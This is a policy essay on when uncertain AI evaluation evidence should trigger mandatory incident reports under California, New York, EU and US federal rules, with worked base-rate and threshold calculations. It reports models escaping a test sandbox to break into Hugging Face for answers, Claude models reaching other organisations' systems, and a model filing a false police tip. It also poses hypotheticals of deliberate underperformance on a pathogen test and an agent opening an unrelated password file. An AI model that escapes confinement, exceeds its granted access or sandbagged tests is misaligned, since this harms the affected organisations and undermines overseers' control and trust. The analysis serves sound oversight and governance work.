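# When ambiguous evaluation evidence should trigger a mandatory safety report

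## Reports, triggers and uncertain evidence

A reporting duty is a legal or otherwise binding obligation to tell an authority about a defined event or finding within a set time. Drug companies have such duties when patients fall ill, as do firms that lose personal data. Several governments now impose them on developers of the most capable AI models. These duties are easy to apply to a disaster but much harder to apply to inconclusive evidence of danger. Developers still have much discretion. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its confines, and that governments want this to change.

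Three invented cases show the difficulty.

### Three signals

A developer tests whether a new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Experts have split the work into six stages. The model handles the first four well, gives a wrong answer at the fifth and runs out of time before the sixth. This result could mean that the model can't do the hard part and offers little more than a good textbook would. It could also mean that the model would have finished with a better prompt, more attempts or a search tool, none of which the testers tried, or that it detected the test and deliberately underperformed. The testers would see the same result in each case, and they can't safely find out which explanation is right by having a novice attempt the work in a laboratory.

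A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into computer systems. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers often remove protections that ordinary users would meet, which makes the test itself risky. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, in which OpenAI researchers switched off the filters that block high-risk hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

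In the second invented case, an engineer asks an AI agent to speed up some slow software. Halfway through, the agent opens a file of passwords for an unrelated system, reads it, then goes back to work and finishes the job properly. Its instructions don't mention the file, and its written reasoning doesn't explain why it opened it. The agent may have been looking for a settings file with a similar name, or somebody may have planted text in the software that directed it there. It may also have been collecting access it wasn't supposed to have, and stopped for reasons that weren't recorded.

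The engineer is working from an agent transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did while carrying out a task with tools. It contains the commands, their results and usually some reasoning, but often lacks the context needed to interpret them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The people running the tests had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it a real one. Someone who read only the commands would see a model attacking another organisation's computers, and would need another source to learn about the error.

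In the last case, a security log shows that at three on a Sunday morning an unrecognised machine connected for eleven minutes to a server holding the weights of an unreleased model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or control. The connection could have been an undocumented backup job, an engineer with a new laptop, or a thief. The log doesn't record how much data left the building, and by Monday someone had wiped the machine during routine maintenance.

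### The five parts of a reporting duty

Whether the developer must report any of this depends on five separate choices by the rule's authors. The settings below are invented examples for a rule about access to model weights.

| Part | What it settles | A lenient setting | A demanding setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event or finding the developer must report | Theft of weights that led to harm | Any unauthorised access to weights |
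| Evidential standard | How sure the developer must be that it happened | A finished investigation confirms it | Reasonable suspicion |
| Clock | How long the developer has, and from what moment | Thirty days after the investigation ends | One day after the first alert |
| Recipient | Who gets the report | One office | Several agencies, each with its own form |
| Penalty | What follows if the developer fails to report | Nothing | A large fine for each failure |

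Other features of a reporting system are also worth designing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and sorts reporting systems along seven dimensions, including whether reporters stay anonymous and what the authority does after receiving a report. But someone deciding whether to report an ambiguous log has to deal with the five features above first.

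A rule's trigger alone is a poor guide to how much the rule requires, because a rule can be strict in one part and loose in another. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It also covers near-misses, which fall short of an incident but present a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agent that read the password file might well count as a near-miss. These definitions are broad, but a developer who ignores the guidance faces no penalty. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are binding, but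 as Arnold and Llerena point out, most of the incidents those laws list require that somebody has already suffered harm.

The trigger and the evidential standard are the easiest pair to confuse, because drafters often write one into the other. The same three state laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if it does so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The word "demonstrates" puts an evidential standard inside the trigger, so the developer must have established the danger before it has a duty to report it. Arnold and Llerena think this is backwards, since the purpose of a report is to produce that kind of information, and they find it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualified. California officials have since said that it did not, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, while OpenAI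 did notify authorities in the European Union of the same breach.

A reporting rule must set both the length of the deadline and its starting point. India requires notice of some cyber incidents within six hours, a rule that Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, calls especially onerous. The starting point can matter more than the length. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, which is fairly prompt when measured from detection. The police measured from the event and complained of a delay of roughly two months. A fifteen-day legal limit running from the event would have expired long before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report.

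A short deadline is also easier to meet if the first report can contain little detail. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, developers who have signed up must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within sixty days after that. The first report is preliminary, meaning that the developer makes it before the facts are settled and may later correct or withdraw it. Healey advises basing both the deadline and the contents on what the government intends to do with the information. An agency that hopes to help stop a theft in progress needs a few lines within hours, while one that wants to learn why AI agents open password files unprompted can wait for a fuller report.

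Choosing who should receive a report is harder when several agencies want to hear about the same incident. According to a US government count cited by Healey, 22 federal agencies have reporting requirements for cyber incidents, there are 13 separate forms, and only three agencies accept another's form. Developers can also be penalized for things other than failing to report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that a large developer in California faces a fine of up to $1 million for each breach of its own published safety framework. A developer might reasonably worry that a candid incident report would be used as evidence for such a fine. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try both to gather lessons and to punish, because fear of punishment discourages people from sharing those lessons.

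### False alarms, misses and base rates

Any reporting rule based on uncertain evidence will sometimes lead to false alarms or misses. A false alarm is a report of a danger that does not exist, as when the developer reports a theft and the unknown machine turns out to be the backup server. A miss is a real danger that nobody reports. Lowering the standard of evidence increases false alarms and reduces misses.

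The number of false alarms to expect depends on the quality of the test and on the base rate, which people tend to forget. The base rate is the share of comparable signals that turn out to be real, before anyone weighs the evidence in a particular case. If one in a thousand unexplained connections to a weights server has turned out to be an intruder, the base rate for the next one is one in a thousand, however suspicious it looks.

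The security researcher Stefan Axelsson explained why this matters with a medical example, which *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it catches everyone who is ill but wrongly flags one healthy person in a hundred. If a million people take the test, it flags all 100 who are ill and about 10,000 who are healthy. A person with a positive result therefore has only about one chance in a hundred of having the disease. The test works as specified, but there are so many healthy people that even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than real cases.

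If one patient in ten on a ward had the disease, more than nine in ten of the same test's alarms would be right. A developer therefore cannot judge an alarm from the accuracy of the tool alone.

Computer security has long faced this problem. The 2022 study applied Axelsson's reasoning to software that looks for malicious commands and found far more false positives than its author had expected. Tightening the detector would have reduced them but risked missing real attacks, and the study concludes that it is better to accept more alarms and have human analysts sift them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates that most machine-learning intrusion detectors raise around one false alarm for every hundred harmless events, hardly better than when Axelsson wrote in 2000.

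AI developers now search enough data for this to be a practical problem. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read that much data. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet from inside a test. A first pass flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those in a second pass and found the four incidents that the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. The first pass looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so a flag did not imply that a model had done anything wrong. Even so, a rule that made every flag reportable would have given the recipient far too many reports to handle.

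An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a batch that also had internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that batch. The incident occurred in January, and Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company did not discover it until August. Even a strict reporting rule could not have revealed it sooner unless the rule also required someone to search the transcripts.

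The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that not every anomaly, near-miss or false positive will merit a formal report, and that voluntary channels generally suit the less serious ones better. This is a sound warning about volume, but an alarm that is probably false can still be useful. In Axelsson's example, a positive result raises the chance of disease from one in 10,000 to about one in a hundred. A doctor would not tell the patient she was ill on that result alone, but would order a second test. Whether one chance in a hundred is enough for a report depends on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes that suspected theft of weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model should all trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little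 time to intervene.

### Reporting, publishing and pausing

Telling an authority is one of several ways a developer can respond to a worrying signal, and treating these responses as a single decision causes much confusion. The October guidance has separate practices for shutting down undesired activity, notifying government and sharing information publicly.

A report to an authority can be confidential, and the developer can correct it later, whereas publication also reaches people who might misuse the information and cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows how the two can differ for the same events. Some of the cases involved government websites, so the company briefed the White House and notified each agency concerned. In public, it withheld the organisations' names and much of the detail, partly at their request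 and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It makes sense to require more certainty before publishing than before reporting, and sometimes to report an incident without ever publishing it in full.

Some of a developer's own precautions require less evidence than a mandatory report, and others require more. Blocking the unknown machine and changing the passwords on the weights server takes an afternoon, and a sensible security team would do it on a suspicion too weak to interest any regulator. Cancelling a model's release because it passed four stages out of six is far more expensive, and a company could properly report that result well before it was ready to cancel the release. According to Johnson, the agencies want developers to write down in advance when a test or model should go offline, and want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart.

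Governments can also act on uncertain evidence. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a potential, narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It also said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. That objection is about how much evidence should be needed to block a model, and it would carry much less weight against a rule that only required developers to report such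 a claim and note how little of it anyone had confirmed.

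## What current AI rules require to be reported

No binding rule now in force clearly requires a developer to report the unfinished pathogen test, the agent that opened the password file or the unexplained connection to the weights server. The European Union's rules come closest, because they cover some harms that a developer only suspects its model caused. California's law mostly applies after someone is hurt, as will New York's when it takes effect in January 2027. The White House has demanded far more but has not named a law that requires companies to comply.

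### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

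- **Weights:** someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

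A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

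Under SB 53's injury requirement, a developer whose model weights are stolen and offered for sale has no duty to tell California until the theft results in death or injury. Even then, the developer would have to learn of the injury and trace it to the stolen copy, which may be running in another country under another name.

Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm occurs. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, because developers often try to make their models deceive them so that they can learn to detect it, and a duty to report every success would discourage that work. The exclusion does not cover other evaluations. If a model deliberately failed the last two stages of a pathogen test, the developer could not rely on the exclusion, because the test was designed to measure knowledge of biology. The developer would still have to decide whether underperforming counts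 as a "deceptive technique", which the act does not define, and whether the behaviour demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. California officials took the view that even the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

A developer has 15 days to report after "discovering" an incident. The act sets no evidential standard beyond that word and no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a developer with an unresolved suspicion can plausibly argue that it has discovered nothing yet. The reporting form must include a question about why the incident qualifies, which is awkward to answer for a developer that wants to report an event that may not qualify. A developer can amend its report later if it learns more.

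If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk. This shorter deadline applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, so in most cases it only speeds up a report about something that has already hurt people. If an agent took over the controls of a chemical plant without deceiving its developer, and nobody had been injured yet, neither deadline would apply, despite the urgent danger.

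The Office of Emergency Services must review each report from a developer. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

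SB 53 gives officials some other ways to learn about ambiguous evidence. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The pathogen test result could therefore reach the state in a quarterly summary, though perhaps in one sentence and weeks too late to act on. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company might violate this rule if it announced that its model was no help with pathogens while holding a test result of four stages out of six.

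Employees can go to the authorities on weaker evidence than would oblige their employer to report. The act protects staff who work on these risks if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report this to the attorney general or a federal authority. The whistleblower provisions also define a weights incident more broadly, including damage to property as well as injury. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. The legislature therefore had a broader trigger available and chose not to apply it to companies.

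### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that lawmakers introduced as a separate bill the following month. That bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one very close to California's, including the same four triggers and the same exclusion for evaluations. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

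Developers will have 72 hours to report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the 72-hour deadline as another unique state standard at odds with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. As in California, a 24-hour limit applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

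The rule for when the deadline starts matters more than the shorter deadline itself. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second condition prevents a developer from delaying a report by not reaching a conclusion. If an engineer sees facts on Monday that would convince a reasonable person, the 72 hours start on Monday, even if the company's lawyers are still debating on Friday whether an incident occurred.

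The lower evidential standard does little to get ambiguous signals reported, because the triggers are narrow. A developer that reasonably believes an intruder copied its weights need not report it unless it also reasonably believes that someone died or was injured as a result. It has to report deception by a model only if it reasonably believes that the model's conduct *demonstrated* a greater risk of catastrophe. To get earlier warnings, a legislature has to change the triggers as well as the standard.

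New York can expand its reporting requirements more easily than California can. Its new office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, and its annual reports, starting in 2028, can recommend changes to the law. California's Department of Technology also reviews that state's act each year, but the review covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, so widening the definition of a critical safety incident would probably require another statute.

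Both states also let a developer meet its duty by following a federal standard that the state office has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal guidance document can qualify. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to follow the guidance violates state law, so California or New York could enforce a federal document that is otherwise voluntary. New York would also require a copy of each federal report.

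### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

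The reporting trigger in the EU AI Act still depends on harm. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). In draft guidance on a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act does not define an ordinary "incident" or require anyone to report one.

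Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can choose whether to sign it, and according to act legal, the Commission and the EU's AI Board accept it as an adequate way to show compliance. A developer that hasn't signed still has the duty in Article 55, with no fixed number of days. The code's safety chapter, also in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets these deadlines for signatories:

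| Harm that the model caused or may have caused | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

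The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the code allows for exceptional circumstances. Developers have more time to report a death than a power cut, possibly because the deadlines are meant to let governments respond to events that are still spreading.

Developers must report if they "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm. Suppose a regional power grid fails badly, and the operator's records show that an AI agent changed some settings a few minutes earlier. The developer would have two days to report after learning that the agent ran on its model, even though the cause might turn out to be a faulty transformer. The Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems has similar wording but sets a limit of 15 days after the provider learns of the incident.

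This suspicion, though, is about what caused a harm, not whether it occurred. In the grid example everyone knows that the power went out, but with the weights server the developer doesn't know whether there was a breach at all. The code defines exfiltration broadly, as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so eleven minutes of access would be enough, without proof of copying, if the machine belonged to an intruder and reached the weights. A cautious developer should file, but a reluctant one could argue that the five days don't begin until it knows there was an intruder. It could also argue that the Act's definitions prevail over the code's, and that a breach without consequences has not led to any of the listed harms. That second argument is weaker, because the code would hardly give weight theft its own deadline if theft alone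 were never reportable.

The code makes it fairly easy to file early. An initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. Root-cause analysis can wait for the intermediate reports, due every four weeks, or the final report. If the developer doesn't yet have some of the required information, it says so in the report and files it anyway.

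The European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The firm also found no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, which is strange because the reporting system is built around those stages.

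According to Act legal, the Commission wants developers to track information before anything goes wrong because the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. The wiped machine in the weights case is an example. Signatories must keep what they gather for at least five years, but this doesn't help if routine maintenance destroys the evidence before they gather it.

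The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and it calls for data on near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident. The case of the agent that read the password file would not need its own report. Results of capability evaluations reach the AI Office separately, through a report that signatories send on each model and a detailed description of their evaluations that they must keep and provide on request.

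The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 through measures such as requests for information, access to models and recalls. OpenAI therefore notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach when the reporting duty had either just become enforceable or was about to.

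### The federal position in the United States

On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, said that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They added that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." Anthropic had already told the State Department that one of its models under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. Officials processed none of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full.

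The statement lacks most of what a reporting rule needs. It doesn't define an incident, indicate how sure a company must be that one has occurred, or specify the point from which "immediately" is measured. The task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with "the entities involved and the public", but didn't tell other companies where to send their reports. It also left enforcement and penalties unclear, as Curi and colleagues point out.

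The statement's legal force is doubtful too. It cites no statute but refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the accord he signed with AI leaders "morally binding". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI developers. A company that ignored the statement could probably defend itself in court, but ignoring it would be unwise. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June showed that the government has other means of pressure.

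Read literally, the demand for immediate disclosure leaves developers no time to check whether a suspicion is true. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the task force within about two weeks, but the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". To avoid the same criticism, a developer would have to send a preliminary report within days, based on evidence that neither California nor New York would require it to disclose.

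A more definite system may follow. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, is to build one that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days from its first meeting, to settle how the government should handle AI. It has also urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Including jailbreaks would make the system far broader than the state laws. The system would also need a test of severity, because people constantly find minor ways around a model's safeguards.

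Members of Congress have focused on government powers to intervene and to test models. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. The department could use this power only if it learned of the event in time, so it still matters when a developer must report.

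The most carefully drafted federal definitions are in the voluntary October guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident to include breaches of implicit as well as explicit policies and controls, but only if the agent's actions were "uninstructed", meaning that neither its operator nor an adversary directed them. So if somebody planted text in the software that sent the agent to the password file, the agencies would not treat the episode primarily as a control incident. If the agent went there by itself, the episode could be a control incident, or a near-miss if the agent came close to compromising a control but did not. The developer therefore can't classify the event until it settles whether anyone directed the agent, which the transcript leaves open.

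The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system causes the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. A person trying to steal model weights from a server would be a cybersecurity incident. For cybersecurity incidents, the agencies point to an older federal definition, which includes anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality of information without lawful authority.

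The agencies ask each developer to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and list severity scores as an area for future work. Two developers could therefore put the same transcript in different categories without either being wrong. State law could unintentionally make a developer's own criteria binding. Large developers in California and New York must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they face fines for breaking it. A developer that promised in its framework to report every near-miss to the government would create an enforceable duty for itself, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less.

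### Waiting for harm or acting on suspicion

California, New York and the EU's AI Act mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. The EU's code also covers harm that AI is only suspected of causing, and the federal guidance calls for reports of dangerous conduct even if nobody was affected. The White House statement could be read as requiring harm or as covering dangerous conduct alone.

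Waiting for harm before requiring a report has advantages. An injury is fairly easy to recognise, so a developer can tell when it must report and a court can tell when it failed to, which matters if a mistake may cost $1 million. Waiting also keeps the number of reports small enough for an office to read, and lets developers provoke bad behaviour in tests without informing the state each time. Politics mattered too, because California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a legislature that insisted on broad triggers might have ended up with no law. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

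But narrow triggers conflict with SB 53's purpose. The law's opening findings call for prompt reports so that authorities know of "ongoing and emerging risks", including new capabilities that may threaten the public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes a dilemma: governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing more evidence. A trigger that requires a death or an injury will produce very little while the evidence is still in doubt. Singer and colleagues say California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat how to sort that information as a choice to make at the start, and this choice would become more important if the state asked for more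 information.

The argument for waiting until someone is injured is weakest for stolen weights. Nobody can recall a copied model, so a report made after the first injury comes after the best chance to trace the thief or warn likely victims. The argument is stronger for odd behaviour in transcripts, because there are many more possible cases and most are probably harmless. A partly passed capability test may involve no incident, so California's quarterly summaries and the EU's model reports suit it better than incident reports do, provided that a worrying result doesn't have to wait three months for the next summary.

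The table applies each rule to the facts known at the start of the three cases. The quoted words determine the answer.

| Rule | Pathogen test, four stages of six | Agent that read the password file | Unknown machine on the weights server |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | **Not reportable.** No harm, and nothing shows "deceptive techniques"; may appear in a risk summary | **Not reportable.** Nothing "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | **Not reportable.** No "death or bodily injury" |
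| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | **Not reportable.** Same triggers as California | **Not reportable.** No "reasonable belief" that the model demonstrated such a risk | **Not reportable.** A "reasonable belief" in theft alone is not enough |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | **Not reportable** as an incident. The model has not "led to" any harm; the AI Office can ask for the results | **Not reportable** on these facts. At most a "near miss" | **Unclear.** "Suspect with reasonable likelihood" covers the cause of a breach, perhaps not its existence |
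| White House statement (legal force uncertain) | **Unclear, probably not.** A test score is hardly an "incident" | **Unclear.** "Incidents involving their models" has no definition | **Unclear.** A theft by a person may or may not "involve" the model |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | **Not covered.** No "uninstructed actions" | **Unclear, probably covered** as a near-miss or incident, unless an "adversarial source" directed the agent | **Not a control incident** unless an agent made the connection; possibly a cybersecurity incident that "imminently jeopardizes" information |

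## Choosing the probability at which to report

The phrase "reasonable belief" doesn't specify how probable a danger must be before a developer reports it. Evidence comes in degrees, but a developer either sends a report or doesn't, so somebody has to choose a threshold, openly or not. Doctors face the same problem when a patient may be ill. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between graded evidence and a yes-or-no decision. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to calculate one in 1975. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to decisions such as referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is similar to a developer telling an authority about a possible danger.

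### The expected-cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, and C_M the cost of a miss, counting only the loss that a report would have averted. A developer that reports wastes C_F if the danger turns out not to exist, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. A developer that stays silent has an expected cost of p × C_M. Reporting is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

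**p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)**

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give Pauker and Kassirer's version as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. The two formulas are the same, with C_M in place of B and C_F in place of H.

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a developer receives alerts about unusual access to its model weights. A false alarm costs $0.2 million in staff time, legal fees and officials' attention. One theft in ten leads to a loss of $1 billion, and a prompt report would let the authorities and likely victims avert a fifth of that loss. Failing to report a theft therefore costs, on average, $1 billion × 0.1 × 0.2, or $20 million. The threshold for reporting is a theft probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 20), or about 1%.

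The formula should count only the loss that a report could avert, because most of the $1 billion loss would occur even if the developer reported the theft at once. Counting the whole $1 billion would lower the threshold to 0.02%. If a report could avert only a thousandth of the loss, a miss would cost $1 million and the threshold would rise to about 17%. If a report could avert nothing, no probability would be high enough to justify one. So an authority without the staff or powers to act on reports has a weak claim to receive them, and a legislature that widens a reporting duty without funding the recipient may prevent little additional harm. The averted loss can include later harm, however, since a report that comes too late to stop one theft may still help other developers fix the same vulnerability.

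Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice. In the example, p is the probability of a theft, and C_M already accounts for the nine in ten thefts that cause no harm. An engineer who also lowers p because most thefts are harmless will report too rarely.

Their model also lets a decision-maker weigh the harm of treatment more or less heavily than the harm of disease. A developer has obvious reasons to weigh false alarms and misses differently from the public. Suppose a false alarm costs the developer $2 million, including the effects of embarrassment and nervous investors, and it would bear only $2 million of the loss from a miss. Its own threshold for reporting would then be 50%. This difference between the developer's costs and the public's is a good reason to make reporting mandatory, and whoever writes the rule should set the threshold using the costs to everyone.

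Nobody can estimate these costs precisely. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that even in medicine there is no consensus on the best way to find the threshold. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, and a rough ratio is often enough. If a miss cost $2 million instead of $20 million, the threshold would be about 9%, and a developer would still have to report a danger with a 14% chance of being real.

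### What a test result does to the probability

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 alerts are real thefts, a base rate of 2%. The developer has a forensic check that catches 80% of real thefts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless alerts.

| | Positive check | Negative check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real theft | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |
| Share that are real | 14% | 0.45% | 2% |

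With a threshold of 1%, the developer should report the 114 positives and not the 886 negatives. About six in seven of its reports will be false alarms, which will cost $19.6 million. The four missed thefts will cost another $80 million, for a total of about $100 million. Reporting nothing would cost $400 million.

An unchecked alert has a 2% chance of being real, which is already above the 1% threshold, so the developer must report every alert it hasn't checked. Only a negative result can remove that duty, and only if the check is good enough. If the check still flagged 10% of harmless alerts but caught less than about 56% of real thefts, a negative result would leave the probability above 1%.

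The same reasoning limits what a clean safety evaluation can prove. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts in which a model produces nothing harmful. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, and an acceptable model does so half as often, the clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 0.77. A starting probability of 2% would fall to about 1.5%, still above the threshold. If the dangerous model's rate is instead one in 100, and the acceptable rate is again half that, the same result would bring 2% down to about 0.15%. A clean result on a test of that size can therefore lift a reporting duty for common faults, but not for rare ones.

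Now suppose that a false alarm costs $5 million, perhaps because each report halts a training run. The threshold rises to 5 / 25, or 20%, and a single positive is no longer enough to trigger a report. A second, independent positive raises the probability to about 57%, which is above the threshold. This figure holds only if the two checks are independent. If both rely on the same faulty log, the second will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

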